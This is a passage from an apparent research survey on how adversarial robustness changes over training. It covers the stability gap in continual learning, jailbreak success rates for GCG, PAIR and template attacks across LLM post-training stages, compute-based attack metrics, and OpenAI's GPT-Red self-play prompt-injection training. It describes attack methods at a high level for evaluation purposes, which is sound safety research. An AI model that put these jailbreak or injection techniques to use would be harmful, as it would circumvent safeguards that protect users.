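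The area doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints. Suppose a run has one checkpoint with 80% accuracy and 25% robustness, followed by a final one with 90% accuracy and 10% robustness. With a straight line between the two points, the area is

$$0.10\times0.90+0.15\times\frac{0.90+0.80}{2}\approx0.22.$$

A run that reached the same two points in the opposite order would have the same area, but its final model would be two and a half times as robust.

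The late loss even increases the score. If the first run had stopped at 25% robustness, its area would have been $0.25\times0.80=0.20$. A new checkpoint that is more accurate than all earlier ones always increases the area, as long as it has any robustness left. The area is a reasonable way to show which trade-offs were available to someone who kept every checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether robustness declined.

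The Caltech-256 results show the difference. LoRA and Adapter, whose robustness declined slightly more gradually, had the two smallest areas, at 0.23 and 0.21. Full fine-tuning had 0.26 and Compacter had the largest, 0.34. (The paper says Compacter's area was 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, but the areas it lists work out at 24%. The 57.5% matches its areas for Stanford Dogs.)

### Short losses in continual learning

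In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and is supposed to remain good at the old ones. Researchers traditionally tested it at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, instead tested it after every update of the weights. They found that accuracy on old tasks often dropped sharply just after a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

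Their main experiments used experience replay, which stores a small sample of old data and mixes it into the training on each new task. The network therefore keeps seeing old examples, which makes the drop surprising. De Lange and colleagues explain it by splitting the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}.$$

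At the end of a task, the network fits the stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero. The first updates on the new task therefore come almost entirely from the new data and damage what the network had learned. As the loss on the stored examples rises, their gradient grows and the network relearns them. A penalty for moving away from the old weights has the same problem, because it is zero before the first update.

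The drop remained even when De Lange and colleagues stored every old example, so storing too little old data isn't the only cause. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, also study joint training, where the network trains on all the old and new data together. They attribute the drop to the path training takes between two good sets of weights. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports sharp drops under joint training for systems that learn from rewards.

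### Minimum accuracy and worst-case accuracy

De Lange and colleagues introduced two summary numbers to capture these drops. Let $A_i(n)$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after iteration $n$, and $e_i$ the iteration at which training on task $i$ ended. While the network trains on task $k$, the average minimum accuracy at iteration $t$ is

$$\text{min-ACC}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ \min_{e_i<n\leq t}A_i(n).$$

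Min-ACC averages the lowest accuracy on each old task since the network finished learning it, even if those lows occurred at different points in training. If two old tasks each drop from 80% to zero at different times, min-ACC is zero, although the average accuracy over the two tasks never went below 40%.

Worst-case accuracy, or WC-ACC, adds the present accuracy on the new task:

$$\text{WC-ACC}_t=\frac{1}{k}A_k(t)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\,\text{min-ACC}.$$

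At the end of a task, WC-ACC can't be higher than the usual average accuracy over all tasks, because the current accuracy on an old task is never below its minimum. *ARROW* (2026) adopts both measures for reinforcement learning and notes that WC-ACC can be calculated at every iteration, while the usual average is defined only at the end of a task.

A third measure, windowed forgetting, is the largest drop within a set number of consecutive evaluations, averaged over tasks. For one task, this is the maximum drawdown limited to a window. The window's length is set in evaluations, not iterations, so a window of ten evaluations covers about ten iterations if the model is evaluated every iteration and about a thousand if it is evaluated every 100 iterations. This makes values from different evaluation schedules hard to compare.

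### The drop disappears as measurements become sparser

De Lange and colleagues repeated their experiments with four intervals between evaluations. Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR10 each divide ten classes into five tasks, and Split-MiniImagenet divides 100 classes into 20. Mini-DomainNet keeps the same 126 classes but changes the image style from task to task, for example from clip art to paintings. The table gives min-ACC in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

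| Measured every | Split-MNIST | Split-CIFAR10 | Split-MiniImagenet | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 iterations | 77.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 100 iterations | 91.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 iterations | 91.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

On Split-MNIST, the worst accuracy appears to be 18 points higher when measured every 100 iterations than when measured every iteration. Although each task lasted about 500 iterations, measuring every 100 can miss the drop in accuracy, which comes straight after the change of task. If the measurements line up with the task boundaries, the first one after each change comes 100 iterations later, when the network has largely recovered, so they miss every drop.

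If the measurements don't line up with the changes, the chance of seeing a drop that lasts $b$ iterations is about $b/s$ when the spacing $s$ is larger than $b$. Measuring every 100 iterations therefore catches a ten-iteration drop about one time in ten. On Split-CIFAR10, measuring every 100 iterations completely missed a fall to zero on the fourth task in two of the five runs.

Min-ACC on Split-CIFAR10 doesn't rise steadily as the spacing grows, since it was lower at 1,000 than at 100. That couldn't happen in a single run if the sparser measurements were a subset of the denser ones, so some of the difference must come from variation between runs or test samples. The difference on Split-MNIST is much too large for such variation to explain.

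On Split-MiniImagenet, the usual average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, while WC-ACC was 4.1% when measured at every iteration. About 3.6 of those 4.1 points came from the newest task, so accuracy on the old tasks was close to zero at its lowest. In another experiment, the tasks were the same handwritten digits at different angles. When the rotation between tasks increased from 10 to 80 degrees, the usual average fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

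Drops this short hardly move a time-weighted mean. A minimum or a maximum drawdown is more suitable if someone measures during the drop. For classes that disappear from the training data and later return, *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) similarly compares accuracy at the return with the lowest accuracy during the absence, because a class can lose half its accuracy and recover before it returns.

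Some drops last long enough for sparser measurements to catch them. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, measured only once per epoch, with 100 epochs per task. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, they still found a min-ACC of 11.9%, with a final average of 25.5%. They then replaced the network's last layer with a rule that picks the class whose average features are closest, calculating those averages from all the training data seen so far. This raised min-ACC to 35.5%. The internal features were the same, so most of the instability came from the last layer. Min-ACC counts both temporary and lasting drops, so part of the loss was probably permanent.

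### What this implies for attacks

De Lange and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary test data. Their results therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy after a change of task. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy on the same inputs, because an attacker can always leave an input unchanged. If clean accuracy on an old task falls to zero, robust accuracy on that task must be zero too, but if clean accuracy falls only to 73%, robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and 73%.

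Replacing accuracy with robust accuracy in min-ACC would give a worst-case measure of adversarial robustness. The tasks could also be different kinds of attack, since a model trained on one attack after another may lose its resistance to the earlier ones.

A temporary loss matters mainly when people use the model while it is still learning. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause sudden changes to make the model temporarily worse.

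### Choosing when to measure

Measuring robustness after every update is rarely practical. A 15-step PGD attack on 1,000 images takes as much computation as about 117 ordinary training steps with batches of 128, so running it after every step would increase a run's total computation more than a hundredfold.

Testing on fewer images takes less compute, but it can make a loss look larger than it is, whereas measuring less often can hide a real loss. On Split-MNIST, the largest drop within 100 evaluations averaged 20.8 points with the full test sets, 21.2 with 1,000 images per task and 27.8 with 100. Small samples make each measurement noisier, and taking the largest drop tends to select for that noise.

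A better way to save computation is to measure more often where robustness is likely to change:

- After a change in the learning rate. Robust accuracy can peak just after a cut, as it did for Rice and colleagues, so widely spaced measurements could miss the peak and understate the loss.
- After a change in the data, including the start of fine-tuning, a new task or a new training attack. The first measurements should come within a few updates, because the drops in continual learning began almost immediately.
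- Near the end of training, because people usually release one of the last checkpoints. The exact checkpoint they release should always be among those measured. With gaps of 6,000 steps, a run that ended at step 14,000 could otherwise have its last measurement at step 8,700.

For a 200-epoch run with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, one could measure robustness at every tenth epoch, the first five epochs after each cut, and the last five epochs. This schedule takes 34 measurements instead of 200. It would probably catch a gradual decline or a peak just after a cut, but it could miss a brief collapse between measurements, such as one at epoch 63.

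Saving a checkpoint takes much less compute than attacking it, so it makes sense to save more checkpoints than the measurement schedule requires. If two neighbouring measurements differ by several points, the researcher can attack the saved checkpoints between them to find when the change happened. But if robustness drops and recovers between two measurements, they will look the same, so only more closely spaced measurements can catch the loss.

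Researchers should choose the measurement schedule before training, use the same one for every run in a comparison, and report separately any extra measurements made because a result looked suspicious. The paper should also list the training step of each measurement so that readers can calculate a time-weighted mean.

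## Language models through post-training

A natural time to measure a language model's robustness is when its developers switch from one training method to the next. Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint from the end of each stage, so anyone can attack these checkpoints in turn.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model writes fluently but has hardly learned to refuse anything. Developers call the rest of training post-training, and it often has three stages.

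In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers collect requests $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. Some of the requests are harmful and have a refusal as their answer, so this is usually where the model learns to refuse.

Preference optimisation comes next. Each request now has two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, minimises

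$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does.

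Many developers finish post-training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that pass.

Unlike adversarial training, these three stages don't attack the current weights at every step, although their data may include known jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's refusals). The later stages also do little to preserve refusals of harmful requests unless their data or rewards encourage them. For example, a program that checks mathematics doesn't reward such refusals.

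### Tulu 3: robustness peaks after the first stage

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked the base model and the three post-training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used 200 behaviours from HarmBench and allowed each attack up to ten queries per behaviour. A separate Llama model judged every reply, and an attack counted as successful as soon as one reply passed. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, which varied the attacks but not the training.

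GCG is a gradient-based attack that needs the model's weights. PAIR is an iterative attack in which a second language model rewords the request after each refusal. JailBroken is a template-based attack that uses ready-made wordings. The table gives the success rate of each attack, and its last column is one minus the average of the three rates.

| Stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken | Mean robustness |
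|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SFT | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DPO | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| RLVR | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

From SFT to RLVR, robustness falls by 23 points against GCG, 37 against PAIR and 40 against JailBroken. Each fall is also the maximum drawdown for that attack. The final checkpoint, which people would normally use, is much easier to attack than the SFT checkpoint two stages earlier.

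The timing of the loss depends on the attack. Nearly all of the loss against GCG and PAIR occurs during DPO, and RLVR adds only 2 points for GCG and 4 for PAIR. Against JailBroken, robustness falls 17 points during DPO and another 23 during RLVR. Someone who tested only with GCG and PAIR would conclude that RLVR barely reduced robustness.

The pattern also appeared on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, where the success rates were 0.34, 0.40 and 0.51 after SFT and 0.58, 0.78 and 0.88 after RLVR. This is weaker confirmation than an independent benchmark would give, because the two benchmarks share some behaviours and the same model judged both.

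Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest the cause is that DPO overfits to a fixed set of preference pairs containing few attacks, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards make careful refusals less important. They took these explanations from other papers and didn't test them. They also note that Tulu 3's developers had reported that safety declined after both stages.

### Counting the attacker's computation

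With a budget of ten queries, ASR is the same for a model that complies at once as for one that complies on the tenth try. It also treats all queries as equally costly, although GCG tests 128 candidate texts for each query it makes. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about

$$C\approx 2NL$$

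operations, so a 250-token reply from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion, or 4 TFLOPs.

Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of attacks that succeed within $\lambda$ queries, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation used by then. Plotting $\hat R$ against $\bar C$ gives a risk-compute curve, which the paper summarises with two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which at least half of the attacks have succeeded:

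$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\geq 0.5\}.$$

Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation used:

$$\text{AE}=\frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}}\int \hat R\,d\bar C.$$

A robust model has a high $C_{@0.5}$ and a low AE. The printed AE formula gives a unitless number between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation must also divide by computation. The following table gives $C_{@0.5}$ in TFLOPs and AE in thousandths of risk per TFLOP.

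| Stage | $C_{@0.5}$, GCG | $C_{@0.5}$, PAIR | $C_{@0.5}$, JailBroken | AE, GCG | AE, PAIR | AE, JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 39.0 | 53.3 |
| SFT | never | never | 52.4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 18.9 |

Attacks with the same ASR can need different amounts of compute to reach 50% risk. All three attacks always succeed against the base model, but GCG needs 6.4 times as much compute as JailBroken to reach 50%. After RLVR the ratio is almost 20, so an attacker who wants to save compute would choose the templates.

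However, the threshold can exaggerate a change. Under GCG, the result goes from "never" after SFT to 521 TFLOPs after DPO, but the success rate after DPO is only 0.52. With a threshold of 60%, the result would be "never" for both stages. "Never" means only that the attack didn't reach the threshold within ten queries, which is very few for GCG, since it usually runs for hundreds of steps.

Average efficiency is useful when an attack stays below the threshold. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% against the SFT checkpoint, but PAIR increased risk seven times as much per TFLOP as GCG did.

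None of this changes the order of the stages much. By all three measures, SFT is the most robust stage against every attack, and RLVR is the least robust apart from the base model, or level with DPO. The compute measures also show how much less computation an attack needs at the later stages, with the amount JailBroken needs to reach 50% risk halving between SFT and RLVR.

The absolute values are less trustworthy. They include the judge's computation, and according to the paper, the judge, which also has 8 billion parameters, reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per reply. By the formula above, reading one reply takes at least 29 TFLOPs, but the table lists only 9.2 TFLOPs for the whole attack on the base model. Comparisons between stages should be safer because the judge is the same throughout.

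Measuring attacks by computation also makes larger models look more robust, because each attack step takes more computation. For the Qwen2.5 models, $C_{@0.5}$ under GCG rises twentyfold, from 20.0 TFLOPs at 0.5 billion parameters to 399.7 at 7 billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and takes 14 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase would appear even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps on both models. Checkpoints from one run are the same size, so comparing them avoids this problem, although a checkpoint that writes longer replies still takes more computation to attack.

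### SafeRL: opposite changes in one average

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version its developers trained further to be safer. The average success rate over the three attacks hardly changed.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, SafeRL | $C_{@0.5}$, Qwen3-4B | $C_{@0.5}$, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.36 | 0.67 | never | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 0.75 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
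| JailBroken | 0.86 | 0.83 | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.75 | – | – |

The safety training made the model 23 points more robust to PAIR but 31 points less robust to GCG. On JailbreakBench, GCG's success rate also rose, from 0.28 to 0.63. The average alone shows no benefit from the training. The worst-attack figure improved, as the highest success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

Which change matters more depends on the threat model. GCG needs the weights, so outsiders couldn't use it directly on SafeRL if a company kept the model behind an interface. But SafeRL's weights are public, so anyone can download them and run GCG, the attack that became more effective.

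Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned from attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces odd strings of text unlike anything in that training. This plausibly explains why the extra training would not help against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled.

The risk-compute curves for PAIR show that the original model was harder to break at low levels of computation, and SafeRL was harder to break only at higher levels. A comparison with a small compute budget would therefore have reversed the ranking.

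Robustness also changed unevenly across harm categories. With the JailBroken attack, reaching 50% risk on SafeRL took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. The attack was more efficient against SafeRL than against the original model for cybercrime and illegal activities.

### OLMo 3: direct requests instead of attacks

A model can also give harmful help when someone simply asks for it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sent each checkpoint harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench (436 requests) and AILuminate (1,200), with no attack to disguise them. Another language model judged one reply to each request. The unsafe rate is the share of replies it judged harmful.

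OLMo 3 has two main branches that start from the same base model. Instruct models answer straight away, while Think models first write out their reasoning. Both branches go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives the unsafe rates of the final answers in per cent.

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
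| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

As with Tulu 3, SFT brought most of the improvement and DPO undid some of it, in both branches and on both benchmarks. In the Instruct branch, the SFT checkpoint has the lowest unsafe rate on both benchmarks. In the Think branch, it has the lowest rate on AILuminate, but the final checkpoint has a lower rate on SORRY-Bench. RL reduced the unsafe rate in three of the four combinations of branch and benchmark, so these results don't support a general claim that RL makes models less safe.

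Some of the differences are too small to trust. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings and got 3.0% on SORRY-Bench the first time and 3.9% the second. The final Instruct checkpoint also scored 3.9%, so there may be no loss after SFT on that benchmark. On AILuminate, the two SFT runs differed by 0.6 points, while the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8% between SFT and RL, so that loss looks real.

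A model's unsafe rate can also change while its weights stay the same. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, and turning reasoning on raised the 1.7-billion-parameter version's unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8%, a bigger change than any between SFT and RL in the table. The reasoning setting, like the attack, therefore has to stay the same at every checkpoint.

For the same requests and judge, the success rate of an attacker who may try anything is at least the unsafe rate for direct requests, just as robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The attacker's success rate can be far higher. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles and tested several finished models. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests, but with 91.5% when they were rewritten in the most effective style.

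Averaging over the styles hides much of the effect of rewording. Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, complied with 23.2% of the original requests, 21.0% on average over the 20 styles, and 58.5% in the most effective style. The average is low partly because some styles encode or translate the request, and a model that fails to decode a request counts as safe. This test was not run on the OLMo 3 stages, so the Instruct SFT checkpoint might not be the safest against reworded requests.

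### Causes, and changes between stages

The weaker refusals after DPO in the two tables could come from the method itself or from the particular answer pairs, because each stage changes both the data and the objective. Five experimental versions of OLMo 3, which skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, show how much the choice of task can matter. On SORRY-Bench, training on following instructions lowered the unsafe rate from 39.0% to 10.3%, while training on general tasks raised it to 55.7%.

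Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 both come from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. Their similar results may reflect a shared approach to post-training, and other developers' models could behave differently.

Four checkpoints also can't show a peak halfway through SFT or a brief drop at the start of DPO. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced a denser series by fine-tuning finished models on harmless data and testing them repeatedly along the way. They report an "attack success rate", but they test only direct harmful requests and count every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

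Fine-tuning a small Llama model on ordinary harmless data left the attack success rate close to its starting value, at 0.04 after 1,000 steps. This suggests that further training doesn't weaken refusals by itself, though the fine-tuning was light and used only 1,000 examples. With some specially altered harmless data, the rate rose early in training and had partly or largely fallen back by step 300, while with other data the increase lasted. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed much of the temporary loss of robustness, just as it would miss the stability gap in continual learning.

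Safety can also peak partway through a training run meant to improve it. Latif and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a reward for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. They measured the reward on separate requests every 50 iterations. With all three training methods, the reward peaked at iteration 150 of 300, so they kept the checkpoints from that iteration.

Here too, reward during training was a poor guide to robustness under other conditions. The method with the highest average training reward, 0.855, lowered the unsafe rate on new requests from 15.4% to only 15.2%. Another method, with a reward below 0.80, lowered it to 9.9%. During training, the model received an extra safety instruction that was absent from the final test. The methods were also trained on different sets of requests, so these results don't show which method is better.

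### Judges and blanket refusals

Automated judges make mistakes, and repeated queries multiply them. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly passes 2% of its replies. With ten queries per behaviour, the measured success rate would be

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%.$$

Such errors could account for part of GCG's 31% success rate against the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3. Ehghaghi and colleagues include, as an example of a successful attack, a reply about sharing open-source software, which is legal.

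Judges can also give very different results for the same checkpoint. On SORRY-Bench, the main judge rates 3.0% of replies from the Instruct SFT version of OLMo 3 as unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge classifies 14.2% as complying. Both judges give higher rates after DPO, and I would trust that shared direction more than either figure alone.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model refuses everything. Wang and colleagues trained one model to give the same refusal every time. Its attack success rate was 0.00, but it also refused all 200 harmless requests. With more varied refusals, the rate was again 0.00, and the model refused 66.5% of harmless requests.

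The Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 comparisons use only harmful requests. The SFT checkpoints may therefore look best partly because they refuse more requests of every kind, or because they are less capable of giving useful answers. Sending each checkpoint a few hundred harmless requests would show whether it refuses too much, and would take little computation compared with the attacks.

### From one release to the next

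Robustness can also fall between released models, although a series of releases is not a training run. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models and found success rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%. The third generation did worse than the second and fourth in every comparison, but each model had only three runs, the models ranged from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and a second judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it checked. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar setback between two of Anthropic's models. Across two types of attack, the success rate rose from 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 to 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. About two thirds of the rise came from attacks that make a single attempt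 at persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. However, Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of the rise may come from a stronger attacker rather than a weaker defence.

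## Attackers that change during training

In most of the comparisons so far, the attacker had the same methods and budget at every checkpoint. Some training methods deliberately change the attacker during the run, either by adding new kinds of attack or by training the attacker together with the model it attacks. The attack success rate logged during such a run reflects changes in both the attacker and the model.

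When the attacker also learns during training, the attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show how the defender's robustness changed. An ASR that stays at 30% throughout could mean that neither side learned anything, or that both improved a great deal and their gains cancelled out. A rising ASR could mean a weaker defender or a stronger attacker.

### New attacks in sequence

The ambiguity is easiest to remove when researchers choose when the attacks change. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) train a classifier against one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for 10 epochs each time a new type of attack appears. Their main CIFAR-10 sequence starts with an $\ell_2$ attack, followed by StAdv (which shifts parts of the picture slightly), an $\ell_\infty$ attack and ReColor (which changes the colours).

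If the network trains only on the newest attack, it tends to lose robustness to the older ones. To reduce this loss, they add a penalty based on the network's logits, the raw scores it gives to each class before it turns them into probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the logits of picture $x$, and $C(x)$ the altered versions of it that an attack allows. The furthest that the attack can move the logits is

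$$r_C(x)=\max_{z\in C(x)}\lVert h(z)-h(x)\rVert_2.$$

Training adds the average of this distance over the $m$ training pictures to the usual loss under attack, $\mathcal{L}$, and so minimises

$$\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_C(x_i),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. TRADES is similar, but it compares output probabilities instead of logits.

The argument for the penalty takes two steps. If the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance between logits, an attack that moves the logits by a distance $r$ can raise the loss by at most $Mr$. The losses under two attacks are therefore both close to the loss on the unaltered picture, so they can't be far from each other. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the distance $r_C$ under the first and second attack,

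$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\leq \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

Here $D$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of pictures $n$ grows. If fine-tuning keeps the loss under the new attack low and both distances are short, the loss under the old attack must be fairly low too.

The bound is more a motivation than a guarantee. The penalty directly reduces the distance only for the attack currently used in training. The theorem also requires a bounded, continuous loss, but the usual training loss is unbounded and the error rate is discontinuous. A small difference between attacks doesn't by itself make a network robust, because a network that gave every picture the same scores would show no difference.

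The table shows robust accuracy in per cent after each step of training on only the newest attack. The last two columns cover all four attacks at every step, including those the network hasn't trained on yet.

| Penalty | Newest attack | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | ReColor | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | $\ell_2$ | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 36.3 | 1.2 |
| No | StAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 37.0 | 5.9 |
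| No | $\ell_\infty$ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| No | ReColor | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 42.3 | 2.5 |
| Yes | $\ell_2$ | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 54.4 | 31.3 |
| Yes | StAdv | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 54.0 | 21.1 |
| Yes | $\ell_\infty$ | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 56.8 | 36.6 |
| Yes | ReColor | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 46.0 | 19.2 |

Without the penalty, robustness to StAdv rose to 54.5% and then fell to 3.9%, almost where it had started. The average over the four attacks still ended 6 points higher than it began. Robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks fell by 24 points and then recovered fully when the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, presumably because both attacks make small changes to pixel values. With the penalty, robustness to StAdv fell by 36 points instead of 51.

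Continuing to train on the old attacks preserved more robustness. In another version, each batch uses one of the known attacks, and attacks with high recent error are chosen more often. With this version, robustness to StAdv fell by 9.5 points without the penalty, from 54.3% to 44.8%, and by 6.6 points with it, from 65.1% to 58.5%.

Dai and colleagues report union robustness both for the attacks known at each step and for all four attacks. Only the second measure is comparable across steps, because it counts the same attacks each time. For the version with old attacks and the penalty, union robustness over known attacks falls from 69.8% to 55.8%, 35.7% and 34.9% as more attacks are counted. Over all four attacks, it goes from 31.3% to 15.3%, 35.5% and 34.9%, so the final network is slightly more robust than the first.

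Each figure comes from the epoch that did best on the known attacks, so it would not show a brief drop within a step, like the stability gap in continual learning.

### GPT-Red: an attacker that learns

In continual robust training, each type of attack keeps its own method throughout. In self-play, the attacker is a model that trains alongside the defender. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI used self-play to train a language model to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a message, web page or file to turn a model against the wishes of its user or developer. One round goes roughly like this:

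1. Choose a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and the one place where the attack may go.
2. Let the attacker try out attacks on the defender and submit one. The trial runs don't count.
3. Check that the attack keeps to the rules, and give it no reward if it doesn't.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker if it reached its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the task.
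6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

In smaller experiments on how the attacker and defender develop, the attacker tried to make a model break a higher-priority instruction. During training, the ASR repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and rose as the attacker found another. This shows that both were learning, but not whether the defender became more robust overall.

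Wallace and colleagues tested the defender on separate prompt-injection benchmarks at intervals during training. Its average robustness rose almost steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than that of defenders trained against attackers that weren't trained, even when those attackers could try out their attacks first. The benchmarks don't change with the attacker in the run, so this curve is a robustness trajectory in the usual sense. However, it covers a narrower range of attacks than this suggests, because five of the six direct-injection benchmarks they describe contain attacks found by GPT-Red.

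To check that the attacker hadn't lost old skills while adapting to its newest opponent, attackers from different points in training were also run against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were nearly always better at breaking every defender, including much earlier ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks with the lowest success rates and tested it on the other half. The researchers also held out one dataset from each area of use and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best one. When GPT-Red attacked each model with new attacks, its success rate fell with every release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

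That last result is impressive, but the test somewhat favoured GPT-5.6, which had trained on attacks from the same attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition, but they were attacking older models and couldn't adjust to this one.

### Reading an attacker-defender matrix

An attacker-defender matrix gives the result of every attacker checkpoint against every defender checkpoint. Let $R(a,d)$ be the share of attacks by attacker $a$ that defender $d$ withstands. The invented example below shows $R(a,d)$ in per cent for a run with three saved attackers and three saved defenders.

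| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 70 | 85 | 40 |
| Attacker 2 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Attacker 3 | 30 | 55 | 70 |

The diagonal pairs each defender with the attacker from the same point in training. The training log records these entries, which stay at 70 throughout. The diagonal would look the same if neither player had learned anything, because all nine entries would then be 70.

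Each row is a robustness trajectory that tracks the defender against one fixed attacker. The defender improves at every step against attackers 2 and 3, but its score against attacker 1 rises from 70 to 85 and then falls to 40. The final defender therefore withstands most attacks from the newest attacker but fewer than half of those from the oldest.

Each column shows one defender against successive attackers. Defenders 1 and 2 do worse against each later attacker, which shows that the attacker is improving. Defender 3, however, does worst against attacker 1. The lowest entries in the three columns are 30, 55 and 40, so defender 2 has the best worst case.

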